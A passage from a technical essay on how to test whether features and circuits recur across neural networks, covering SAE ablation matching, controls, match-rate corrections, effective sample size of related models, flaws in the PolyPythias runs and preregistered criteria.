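summed over the images. A pair passes if *ε* is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. A match that produced the right change at half strength would just pass. If its change had the right size but the wrong direction, it could be off by up to about 29 degrees. The error does not separate direction from strength, so a match with no effect at all scores 1, and so does a match that produces exactly the right change at twice the strength.

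Li used three settings, each with five SAEs. He drew 128 latents at random from each SAE and looked up their matches in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. In the table, a pair is a strong match if the cosine similarity between its two decoder directions and that between its two encoder directions are both above 0.7.

| Setting | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed | Strong matches | Strong matches that passed |
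|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 304 (59%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 1,057 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 1,790 (89%) |

Every match that passed was strong, but many strong matches failed, including 208 of the 512 at DINOv2 layer 6. Pass rates ranged from 7.5 to 61 per cent with a bound of 0.1 and from 16 to 75 per cent with a bound of 0.5, but the order of the settings stayed the same. A second set of 500 images gave almost the same counts as the first.

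Both SAEs in each pair describe the same layer of the same model, so the pass rates are reseeding ceilings for this test. If 12 per cent of pairs passed when a researcher compared two different models using SAEs like those at DINOv2 layer 6, that result would not be evidence that the models differ.

The passes were also concentrated in certain latents. At DINOv2 layer 6, 50 of the 640 sampled latents passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. If every latent had the same independent 12 per cent chance of passing with each match, we would expect fewer than one to pass with all four.

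### Negative and positive controls

In the first control, Li replaced the second SAE with one in which only the decoder directions stayed fixed at their random starting values during training. None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. These SAEs also had more active latents and reconstructed the layer less well, so their directions were not the only difference from the trained SAEs. The shuffled matches mentioned earlier avoid this problem because they come from the trained SAEs, and none of them passed either. In a third control, Li trained SAEs on random vectors with the same covariances as the real activations, and one pair in 5,120 passed.

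These controls show that false passes are rare. A positive control tests whether the procedure misses real matches. Li copied each SAE and reordered the latents in the copy. He also rescaled every decoder direction and adjusted the activations to compensate, so each latent still added exactly the same vectors to the layer. The procedure found the right partner for every latent, and all 640 pairs in each setting passed.

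This rules out many simple mistakes in the matching and ablation steps. But an exact copy is the easiest counterpart to detect, so the control does not measure how often the procedure would detect a feature that the second SAE had learned slightly differently.

### Why similar directions can have different effects

Li also made copies that kept every decoder direction but swapped the encoders, which determine when each latent is active. Every latent then had a partner with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but the partners added the same vector to different parts of the images. None of the 640 pairs in any setting passed.

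Trained latents can differ in the same way, only less severely. Li derived a formula for the error at the layer where the ablation takes place, before the later layers have any influence:

layer error = 1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*,

where *c* is the decoder cosine, *ρ* is the cosine between the two latents' activations across all image patches, and *r* is the overall strength of the second latent's activations divided by that of the first. The error is small only if all three are close to 1:

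| Decoder cosine (*c*) | Activation cosine (*ρ*) | Relative strength (*r*) | Layer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.36 |

For given *c* and *ρ*, the lowest possible error is 1 − (*cρ*)². An error of 0.25 or less requires *cρ* to be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7, the usual threshold for a match, has a layer error of at least 0.51 even if both latents are active in exactly the same places. Many published match rates include pairs that would fail this test.

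The later layers rarely changed the result. A rule that predicted a pass whenever the layer error was at most 0.25 was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li added this rule after seeing the first results, but it did about as well on a second sample of latents. At DINOv2 layer 6, the rule takes about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 for the full test.

The rule was clearly wrong about one pair at DINOv2 layer 11, which had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45 on a third set of images. Later layers can evidently amplify a small difference between latents, so Li recommends screening pairs with the layer error and running the full test when the effect on the output matters.

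### Five reasons a search can miss a shared feature

Suppose a researcher finds a latent for French text in model A and no counterpart among the latents of model B. Model B may lack the feature, but there are at least five other explanations, and each needs its own control:

| Why the search may have failed | Control |
|---|---|
| Several latents in B share the feature | Predict A's latent from a combination of B's latents, and score the prediction on new text |
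| B's directions are rotated relative to A's | Align the models on separate text, or compare whole subspaces |
| The feature is in another layer of B | Search every layer, and do the same in the null baseline |
| The test text rarely or never contains the feature | Use text that activates A's latent |
| B has the feature but its SAE missed it | Look for the feature in B's activations without the SAE |

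Li tested in two ways whether splitting explains the failed matches. One method added latents from the second SAE one at a time, up to eight, choosing the one that helped most at each step. The other used a weighted sum of all of them. At DINOv2 layer 6, the number of passing pairs stayed at 304 with the first method and rose to 345 with the second. Of the 2,048 pairs that were not strong matches, the weighted sum made only two pass. Splitting therefore explains few of the failures in these SAEs. It could matter more when one SAE is much larger than the other, because the larger one has room for several specific latents in place of a general one.

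Rotation can affect all of a model's axes, as in *Features of SAEs are universal*, or only a subspace that different SAEs split along different directions, as in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In the second case, a researcher could ablate all the latents for that subspace in each SAE and compare the effects.

Two models may also compute the same feature at different depths, which is a good reason to search every layer, as Wang and colleagues did with Mamba.

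Testing rare features takes a lot of text. If a latent is active on one token in a million, a sample of 100,000 tokens has about a 90 per cent chance of never activating it. A researcher would need about three million tokens for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it activate at least once, and many more to measure a correlation. Li tested only latents that were active on at least eight images in each of two sets. A latent that does not meet such a requirement is untested, and a study should report it separately from failed matches.

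### When the tool creates the difference

SAEs can miss features even when the features are simple and equally common. In a test by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial activations, all 3,200 features were active equally often and each SAE had 3,200 latents. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. A BatchTopK SAE, which applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of inputs instead of to each input, recovered only three, although it explained about 67 per cent of the variance. If two models had these activations, a researcher who used BatchTopK SAEs could easily have concluded that the models shared almost no features.

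Short training can have a similar effect. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes SAEs trained with limited compute whose reconstruction seemed to have plateaued while their decoder similarity was still within 1.5 per cent of the level for random decoders. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement between activations and between effects lagged behind.

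Joint dictionaries can also create false differences. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared Gemma-2-2B with its chat version. Their first crosscoder had an L1 penalty and produced 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model, because their decoder directions for the original model had almost no length. The researchers identified two ways in which such a latent could be misleading:

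- The original model has the feature in a weaker form, and the penalty shrinks its decoder direction to zero.
- The original model has the feature, but other latents reconstruct it there.

The second can happen because the penalty on a latent is its activation multiplied by the combined length of its two decoder directions. A shared latent with an activation of 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2. Two separate latents, one for each model, have a penalty of 1 each, so the total is the same and the penalty does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs in which one latent seemed exclusive to the original model and the other to the chat model, yet both had the same direction.

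Their control searches the original model's activations directly. It takes the latent's direction and activations from the chat model and calculates the multiple *β* that best fits each model's activations. The ratio

*β* for the original model / *β* for the chat model

is near 0 if only the chat model has the feature and near 1 if both have it equally. The researchers applied the same calculation separately to the part of the activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed. Most of the 3,176 latents turned out not to be specific to the chat model. With a BatchTopK crosscoder, most of the apparently exclusive latents were.

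For separately trained SAEs, a researcher can likewise train a probe to predict, from model B's activations, when a latent in model A's SAE is active. If the probe works on new text, B contains the information even though its SAE has no matching latent. The test needs a control in which the probe is trained on an untrained network's activations, and a successful probe would not show that B uses the information.

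### Correcting a match rate for missed matches

A simple formula shows how much failed matches can distort an estimate. Let *u* be the true share of A's latents that have a counterpart in model B. The search detects a real counterpart with probability *s*, the detection rate, and reports a false one with probability *f*, the false-match rate. The observed match rate is then

*m* = *us* + (1 − *u*)*f*.

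The first term counts real counterparts that the search finds, and the second counts latents without a counterpart that match something anyway. Solving for *u* gives

*u* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. As an illustration, suppose 30 per cent of latents match between two models and the false-match rate is 1 per cent. For the detection rate we can borrow the 42 per cent match rate between SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds. Then

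*u* = (0.30 − 0.01) / (0.42 − 0.01) ≈ 0.71.

So a match rate of 30 per cent would be consistent with about 71 per cent of the latents having real counterparts. About 59 per cent of the unmatched latents would then have a counterpart that the search had missed.

The estimate changes greatly with the detection rate:

| Detection rate (*s*) | Estimated shared fraction (*u*) | Where a match rate like this occurs between seeds |
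|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.00 | Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B |
| 0.42 | 0.71 | The example above |
| 0.60 | 0.49 | |
| 0.75 | 0.39 | *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, GPT-2 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | |

If *s* were below 0.30, the formula would give a shared fraction above 100 per cent, so at least one input would have to be wrong. The false-match rate matters less when it is small. In the example, raising it from 1 to 10 per cent lowers *u* from 0.71 to 0.63.

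These numbers are not an estimate for any real pair of models, because the calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Every latent either has a counterpart in model B or does not, with nothing in between.
- The match rate between seeds is a fair measure of the detection rate between models. This requires the same type of SAE, training and matching rule, and SAEs that do not share their starting weights.
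- Comparing two models is no harder than comparing two SAEs on one model.
- Features that the models share are as easy to detect as the others.
- The null baseline used to measure *f* includes the full search.

The third and fourth assumptions are probably wrong, and they push the estimate in opposite directions. Aligning two models adds errors, which would lower the detection rate and raise *u*. But shared features may be more common in the text than other features, and SAEs detect common features more easily. The detection rate for shared features would then be above 42 per cent, and the true *u* below 0.71.

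The result is also a share of A's latents, so it leaves out any feature that model A represents but its SAE missed. A careful study would measure *s* and *f* separately for common and rare latents and report the range of *u* that those measurements allow.

### What a convincing negative result needs

Before claiming that a feature is missing, a researcher should show that her search finds features she knows to be shared. Artificial data make this possible. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, simulated two models with 2,048 concepts, of which 51 belonged only to the first model and 51 only to the second. They also transformed the second model's directions to imitate a different architecture. Since they knew which concepts were shared, they could count both the differences that were missed and those that were reported falsely.

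Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a standard crosscoder with a modified version that reserves some latents for each model. The modified version found more of the concepts exclusive to one model, especially when it had fewer latents than there were concepts, but it usually produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts that it had labelled as exclusive, an error that can lead to a false claim that a feature is missing from the other model. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because they want to find possible safety problems for further testing. A study of universality would need to keep such errors low or correct for them.

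Larger artificial datasets could provide a detection rate for the formula. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) offers one in which features can be correlated or nested inside one another, and the researcher knows when each is active. She could build two datasets that share a known fraction of features, train an SAE on each, and run her whole search. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds a control to this dataset, an "oracle" SAE that has the true directions and activations of 4,096 features. If the trained SAEs failed to match on their shared features, she could run the same matching on two oracles. The fault would lie in the matching if the oracles also failed to match, and in the trained SAEs if they succeeded.

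Tests on real models need positive controls too, because real features may be harder to find than artificial ones. Without using the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a direction that makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sycophantic. They then translated it into Qwen3-8B through the crosscoder's shared latents. Steering Qwen by adding the translated direction to its activations made it sycophantic in a very similar way. The crosscoder had therefore aligned the two models well enough to transfer at least one behaviour.

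The second requirement is evidence that the supposed difference affects what the models do. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent in Qwen for alignment with the views of the Chinese Communist Party. To test whether it was exclusive to Qwen, they trained a separate linear map between the models' activations and used it to translate the latent's direction into Llama. They then steered both models. In Qwen, steering one way produced propaganda and steering the other way reduced censorship. In Llama, steering had almost no effect across 30 prompts. This is much stronger evidence of a real difference than a missing match. However, most of the latents that seemed exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

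Minder and colleagues measured the effect of many latents at once. They added chat-specific latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder to the original model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. Over the first few tokens of each reply, the half of the latents that seemed most specific to the chat model closed 50 per cent of the gap in predictions, and the other half closed only 6 per cent.

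Even when a test finds a causal difference between two models, the claim should not go beyond that difference. Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that their result means only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to Qwen's direction, not that Llama is unaware of the Chinese Communist Party's views. Similarly, two models might both recognise copyrighted text even if only one refuses to reproduce it. To show that model B has no feature for French, a researcher would also have to find that B performs poorly on tasks that require recognising French. If B can reliably tell French from Spanish, it represents the difference somewhere that the search missed.

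## Which models count as independent samples

Universality is a claim about neural networks in general, so the strength of the evidence for it depends on how many independent models were compared. Even a perfect comparison of two models describes only those two. Ten models that share training data, architecture, tokenizer, code or an ancestor can provide less evidence than two independent models.

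### Galton's problem

In 1889, the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs in more than 300 societies and argued that certain customs occur together because one leads to the other. Francis Galton asked how many of those societies were independent, a question anthropologists still call Galton's problem. If one society had borrowed its customs from another, or both had inherited them from a common ancestor, Tylor had counted one case twice.

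When a feature appears in twelve language models, each may have learned it because it is a good solution, as the universality hypothesis predicts. They may also share it because all twelve were trained on the same dataset, or because eleven are fine-tuned versions of the twelfth. In the last case, training may have produced the feature only once.

Trott argues that interpretability researchers have no clear account of what a representative sample of language models would be. Research and commercial interests determine which models exist, so the available models are not a representative sample of the possible ones.

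### Pairs and effective sample size

Comparing models in pairs can make a sample look larger than it is. Nine models form 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, but the sample is still only nine models. If training went wrong in one of them, the fault affects eight of the 36 similarity scores. Trott's survey of attention heads had 36 models, which form 630 pairs. He fitted a linear regression to the pairs to find out what makes two models develop alike. Unless such a regression accounts for each model appearing in 35 pairs, its standard errors will usually be too small. A researcher can avoid this by shuffling or resampling whole models instead of pairs.

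The models themselves may also depend on each other. Suppose each of *n* models gives a result with variance *σ*², and the results of any two models have a correlation of *ρ*. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the consequence for yes-or-no answers, and the same steps work for any measurement. The variance of the average combines *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances:

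[*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ*²] / *n*² = *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*.

An average of *m* independent results would have a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Ten models count as | A hundred models count as | Upper limit (1/*ρ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
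| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that while the correlation between models stays positive, adding models can raise the effective number of independent samples only up to a limit. At a correlation of 0.6, ninety extra models barely increase that number.

The value of *ρ* depends on the claim. Suppose match rates vary between model families with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and between seeds within a family with a standard deviation of 10. For two models from the same family,

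*ρ* = 12² / (12² + 10²) ≈ 0.59.

Ten seeds from one family would estimate that family's match rate with a standard error of about 3 points. The same ten seeds would estimate the average over all families with a standard error of about 12 points, compared with about 5 for one model from each of ten families. A study of a single family can't measure this *ρ* because it contains no variation between families.

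### What each design varies

Studies of universality can be ranked roughly by how much they change between the things they compare:

| What differs | What recurrence would show | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| SAE seed | The latent does not depend on one run of the tool | The whole model, so there is only one case |
| Model seed | The training recipe produces the feature reliably | Dataset, tokenizer, architecture and code |
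| Data order alone | The feature does not depend on when the model saw each text | The same, plus the starting weights |
| Training data | The feature does not depend on one dataset | Often the tokenizer, architecture and code |
| Architecture | The feature does not depend on one design | Often the dataset and tokenizer |
| Developer | The feature survives many changes at once | Often much of the web text and many published methods |

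Changing the data order alone is a weaker test than changing the whole model seed, but it isolates one cause. Changing the developer is a stronger test, but if a feature or circuit then fails to recur, the failure could have many causes.

The rows also overlap. The five-seed neuron study by Gurnee and colleagues belongs in the second row, and Wang and colleagues compared Pythia with Mamba, which differ in architecture but share a dataset and tokenizer. A new developer can also reuse existing components. AMD developed AMD-OLMo-1B and EleutherAI developed Pythia, but their tokenizers are identical for the first 50,277 tokens, nearly the whole vocabulary.

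### The PolyPythias runs

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of starting weights and data order in *PolyPythias*. They added 45 training runs to the Pythia models, which gives ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. An ordinary seed changes both the starting weights and the data order. For the 160-million-parameter model, they also released six special runs, three meant to change only the data order and three only the starting weights.

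Suppose a researcher compares six new training runs with the original model, and the three with new starting weights all match it less closely than the three with a new data order. An exact rank test compares this result with every way of labelling the runs. There are 20 ways to choose three runs out of six, and two of them separate the high scores completely from the low ones, so the two-sided p-value can't be below 2/20, or 0.10, however large the difference is. With four runs per group, it could be as low as 2/70, or about 0.03. All six scores also depend on the same original model, so any peculiarity of that model would affect them all.

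A grid that combines every set of starting weights with every data order uses the runs better. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) used such a grid, although it varied only the starting weights of a final classification layer. The two sources of randomness contributed about equally to the variation in performance. Three sets of starting weights and three data orders would give nine models. Of their 36 pairs, nine would share starting weights, nine would share a data order and 18 would share neither. To test whether models with the same starting weights are more alike, a researcher could shuffle the starting-weight labels among the three models trained on each data order. This gives 36 distinct arrangements, so the p-value could be as low as 1/36, or about 0.03.

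Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, discovered from the saved checkpoints that the released runs don't follow the plan. Three runs were supposed to have new starting weights. Their weights did differ from the original model's at step 0, but by step 1 the original model's weights had replaced them. The data order was also the original one. Tang and colleagues confirmed that training had continued from the replacement weights by looking at embeddings for token numbers that never occur in the data. Training shrinks these embeddings without changing their direction, and their final directions matched those at step 1 almost perfectly.

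The only remaining difference was a trace of the first gradient in the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. Yet by the end of training, these runs were about as far from the original model as the runs with a new data order were. They therefore show that a small early disturbance can grow, but they don't test the effect of different starting weights.

The other three runs combine the original starting weights with new data orders, but those orders don't match the ones used by the ordinary seeds with the same numbers, as they should have. A researcher who compared data-order run 1 with ordinary seed 1, expecting only the starting weights to differ, would have been comparing models that differed in both starting weights and data order. Tang and colleagues trained new models with different starting weights and the original data order. They also retrained the original model to control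 for changes in the training environment.

The error affects studies that relied on the labels. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared the two kinds of special run and suggested that the influence of different types of training text may depend somewhat more on data order than on starting weights. If it used the released runs, one of the two kinds changed neither the data order nor the starting weights.

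Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied a period early in training when Pythia models prefer the wrong name in sentences about Mary and John. The effect appeared in all nine additional PolyPythias runs they tested, which they describe as varying the seed, the data order or the starting weights. If the nine include any of the three mislabelled runs, those would be close to repeats of the original model. Related reversals during training also appeared in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo, a family from another developer, so the finding doesn't depend on those runs alone.

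The collection has two other traps:

- At 14 million parameters, the collection page, EleutherAI's *PolyPythias*, lists a base model that learned from a version of the dataset without duplicates, according to its model card, EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*. The nine other seeds used the full version. Comparing them with the base model changes the data as well as the seed. This could affect work such as that of Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, who studied attention heads in the main 14-million-parameter model and then repeated part of the analysis on its seeds.
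- At 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4 had sudden spikes in training loss and performed unusually badly. A researcher who picked three of the ten runs at random would have a 47 per cent chance of including neither, and could conclude that training is more uniform than it is.

### Shared mistakes

It is impractical to compare circuits across hundreds of models, but easy to compare their answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 349 models and the other from 71. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong. In the first collection, the two models chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices among the wrong answers. In the second, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent.

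In the first collection, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

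Random guessing is a weak null baseline here. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two unrelated models could both give them. Errors in the answer key would also inflate agreement, because two models that both gave the true answer would appear to share a mistake. This would happen more often with accurate models, so it could explain part of the trend.

More recent results also suggest that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula for effective sample size to the errors of nine models from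 seven families and found that they were equivalent to two independent votes, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44. If nine language models agree that two latents have the same meaning, their agreement may therefore be much weaker evidence than nine independent judgements would be.

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found that five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, with a correlation of about 0.52 between their answers. But because the calculation used answers rather than errors, it also counted agreement on correct answers as dependence and would treat five perfect models as one.

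These correlations show that models from different companies are not automatically independent. But none of them is the right *ρ* for a claim about features or circuits, because two networks can make the same mistakes through different mechanisms. They also don't settle Galton's question of whether the models err alike because they share data and ancestors or because separate training runs converge, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts. To answer it, researchers need to know how the models are related from evidence other than their answers.

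### Family trees and distillation

Researchers can reconstruct some family relationships between models. *PhyloLM* (2024) adapted methods from genetics to build family trees from models' outputs, and exactly recovered the tree for five models in the Mistral family whose creators had disclosed how they were related. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) arranged 37 models in a tree by their shared errors. But these trees measure resemblance, so unrelated models that had converged would also appear close together.

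Weights are better evidence of descent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models started from separate random weights. Its tests correctly identified all the pairs that did not, out of 210 formed by 21 public models, and they worked even when one model had received a lot of further training. However, two models with separate starting weights count as independent in this sense even if they learned from identical text.

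They would also count as independent if one had been distilled from the other, meaning trained on its outputs. Google trained Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on the predictions of a larger model. Distillation, along with shared data and design, may therefore explain part of the similarity that Lan and colleagues found between these two.

Tang and colleagues measured how easily distillation passes on an unrelated trait. They trained a teacher to favour an animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a student on those numbers. They then checked whether the student was more likely to name that animal as its favourite than every control student trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

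| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row was well above its permutation null, so even models with different architectures passed on the preference. In Pythia, the effect was larger for models that shared starting weights than for models that shared a data order. In OLMo, it was larger for models that shared training text (a median gain of 3.4 points) than for models that shared starting weights (2.1 points), so neither starting weights nor training data always matters more.

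The experiment used preferences deliberately implanted in small models, and it did not test whether features or circuits pass from teacher to student. It does show that reading a model's training text is not enough to rule out inheritance, because the student acquired the preference from numbers that contained no reference to an animal.

### Claims about the models people use

Most deployed language models are transformers trained on overlapping collections of web text, and a claim limited to such models can still be useful. An engineer who wants to monitor the next such model needs to know whether it will contain a certain feature, but may not care whether earlier models share that feature because they converged on it independently or because they had similar training data and architectures. These similarities can even make the prediction more reliable, as long as the next model shares them.

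The effective sample size depends on which population the claim is about. Ten Pythia seeds, each with its own starting weights and data order, count as ten independent samples for a claim about the Pythia training recipe. In the earlier example, they counted as about 1.6 for a claim about model families in general. If a researcher has examined all five models that a company uses, dependence between them doesn't matter for a claim about those five, because she isn't generalising to others.

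Trott limited his survey to Pythia models of different seeds and sizes, all trained on the same data. A finding that holds across these models gives good reason to expect the same result in another Pythia seed, but much less reason to expect it in a model with a different architecture trained on chess games or protein sequences.

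## Criteria fixed before the data are seen

A researcher who has settled on a sample of models still has to choose layers, a similarity measure, a threshold, filters and a level of description. If she has six layers, three measures, three thresholds, two filters and two levels to choose from, she can run 216 different analyses. Many of these overlap, but even 14 independent analyses, each with a 5 per cent chance of succeeding by accident, would give her a 51 per cent chance of at least one accidental success. If she makes her choices after seeing the results, she can find universality in almost any pair of models.

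Researchers can inflate their results without being dishonest. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes how this happened in research on people, where having many defensible ways to analyse the data could turn weak evidence into a significant finding. Many fields responded with preregistration, in which researchers write down their hypotheses, analysis and decision rule before they see the data. A preregistered test is confirmatory, whereas hypotheses found by exploring the data need a fresh test before anyone relies on them.

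### How one comparison supports several claims

The same data can support different claims, depending on the summary statistic. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of a model. In some comparisons the average best-match cosine was about 0.90, but only 55 to 65 per cent of latents passed a strict test of recovery. A researcher could report either that the SAEs largely agree or that more than a third of the latents have no counterpart.

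Thresholds have a similar effect on circuits. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), lowering the threshold on a selectivity score from 50 to 30 increases the size of a circuit in Pythia 1B from three attention heads to six. The researchers had set the threshold of 50 on one model and reused it on the others.

The choice of null can reverse the conclusion. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.612 for trained language models and 0.864 for randomly initialised ones. The trained models would probably look similar when compared with a shuffled baseline, but the untrained control suggests that training made them less similar.

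A researcher can also retreat to a weaker claim. If neurons don't match, she can say the layers hold the same information, and if that fails, that the networks use the same algorithm. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say a good explanation is hard to vary, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. They score an explanation by the log-probability it gives the data minus its complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. A universality claim is easy to vary if researchers can move it to a different level after each failed test.

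Gröger and colleagues point out that the original Platonic Representation Hypothesis implies their local version, but not the reverse. The weaker claim can still be correct, but it needed a test on new data because the calibrated results had suggested it. Koepke and colleagues later provided one with much larger image collections.

### A preset test that cannot fail

McCann set four thresholds for judging an explanation of his toy transformer, then applied the same tests to networks trained from different seeds. He compared them using one trained network as the reference, rewritten in a simpler form with its parts labelled.

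| What the test compares | Threshold | Within one seed | Between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (KL divergence, 0 if identical) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Three of four pairs passed |
| Weights after alignment (mean squared difference) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Predicted and measured effects of replacing a component's activation (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
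| Predicted and measured effects of ablation (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | Same measurement as the row above |

Within one seed, the weights match by construction, because the reference is the same network. The two correlations are high because of a mathematical identity. McCann predicted each effect with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient of the loss *L* as an activation moves in a straight line from its average *ā* to its actual value *a*:

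∫₀¹ ∇*L*(*ā* + *t*(*a* − *ā*)) · (*a* − *ā*) d*t* = *L*(*a*) − *L*(*ā*).

The right-hand side is the measured effect of replacing the activation with its average, so the prediction would be almost perfect whatever the network had learned.

A threshold set in advance offers little protection if the measurement can still change. McCann's original plan used a different predictor, which multiplies the gradient at the actual activation by the size of the change. Its correlations with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five seeds. McCann replaced the predictor but kept the threshold of 0.99, and acknowledges that the resulting passes only check the calculation.

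Only the behavioural test could have failed within one seed, and it missed its threshold by a factor of 1.74. McCann reported the miss without loosening the threshold. He also tested a decoy, a copy of the network in which the output weights for bracket depth were blurred. The decoy's divergence was nearly 1,000 times that of the real network, so the test detects serious damage.

The tests between seeds are more informative, and they suggest that the networks agree in function but differ in weights and in what each component contributes. However, refining the alignment search roughly halved the mismatch in weights, so the first search had missed better alignments. A positive control, such as a scrambled copy of the network, could show how many the refined search still misses.

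McCann calls the four thresholds preregistered. The main text traces them to an earlier position piece but gives no registry entry, date or commit. It says the project's only deviation from that piece was a change of training penalty, but it also reports changing the predictor, the method of writing the reference and the number of test samples. The rotation hypothesis came after the failures between seeds, so the four thresholds did not test it.

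### Comparisons that can end undecided

Karl Li, in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, fixed the error bound of 0.25, two controls, a rule for predicting passes from cosines and three comparisons before measuring the main settings. He developed the test on a separate setting that none of the comparisons used. In each comparison, one share had to exceed a baseline share *q* by more than

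min(0.1, (1 − *q*)/2).

The required margin is 10 percentage points for low baselines and shrinks as the baseline approaches 1, where there is less room to improve.

- Matched pairs had to pass the ablation test more often than control pairs. They did in all three settings, though in DINOv2 layer 6 the 95 per cent interval for the share that passed reached down to 9.6 per cent, just below the required margin.
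- The ablation test had to agree with itself across two halves of the images more often than the cosine rule agreed with it. This succeeded in one setting, by a single pair out of 2,560, and in none on fresh images. Li had decided beforehand that one setting would be enough.
- Latents that passed had to keep the same object name in the other SAE. Li required at least 50 named pairs in each group and a name for at least one latent in ten. No setting met these conditions, so he made no comparison.

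Under a rule Li set beforehand, the result for object names counts as neither a success nor a failure. Li also marked every later analysis with a dagger, including the shuffled matches and the layer-error rule, which takes little compute and may be the study's most useful product. He cites no public registration of what he fixed in advance, so readers have to take the timing on trust.

### Predictions without a pass mark

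A theory can also restrict a researcher's choices. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model represents each text as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set, which they call atoms. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE too small to learn every atom will still recover the most common ones. From this and a related theorem they derive three predictions:

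- Many latents in a small SAE recur in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
- SAEs trained on different data share many latents.
- Large enough SAEs have latents for both broad categories and their subcategories.

They tested these on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. For the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of decoder directions in one model and 69 per cent in the other had a match in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different data shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. By comparison, principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, matched across datasets at most 15 per cent of the time, with a median of 1 per cent. On average, recovery of categories at every level was highest in the two largest SAE sizes.

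The predictions are worded as "many" rather than as a number, and the theorem can't supply one because its guarantee depends on an unspecified constant, so a result of 30 per cent might also have counted as support. The cosine threshold of 0.7 came from Paulo and Belrose, which left less room for tuning. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions were already consistent with existing results. They released their code but mention no preregistration in the main text.

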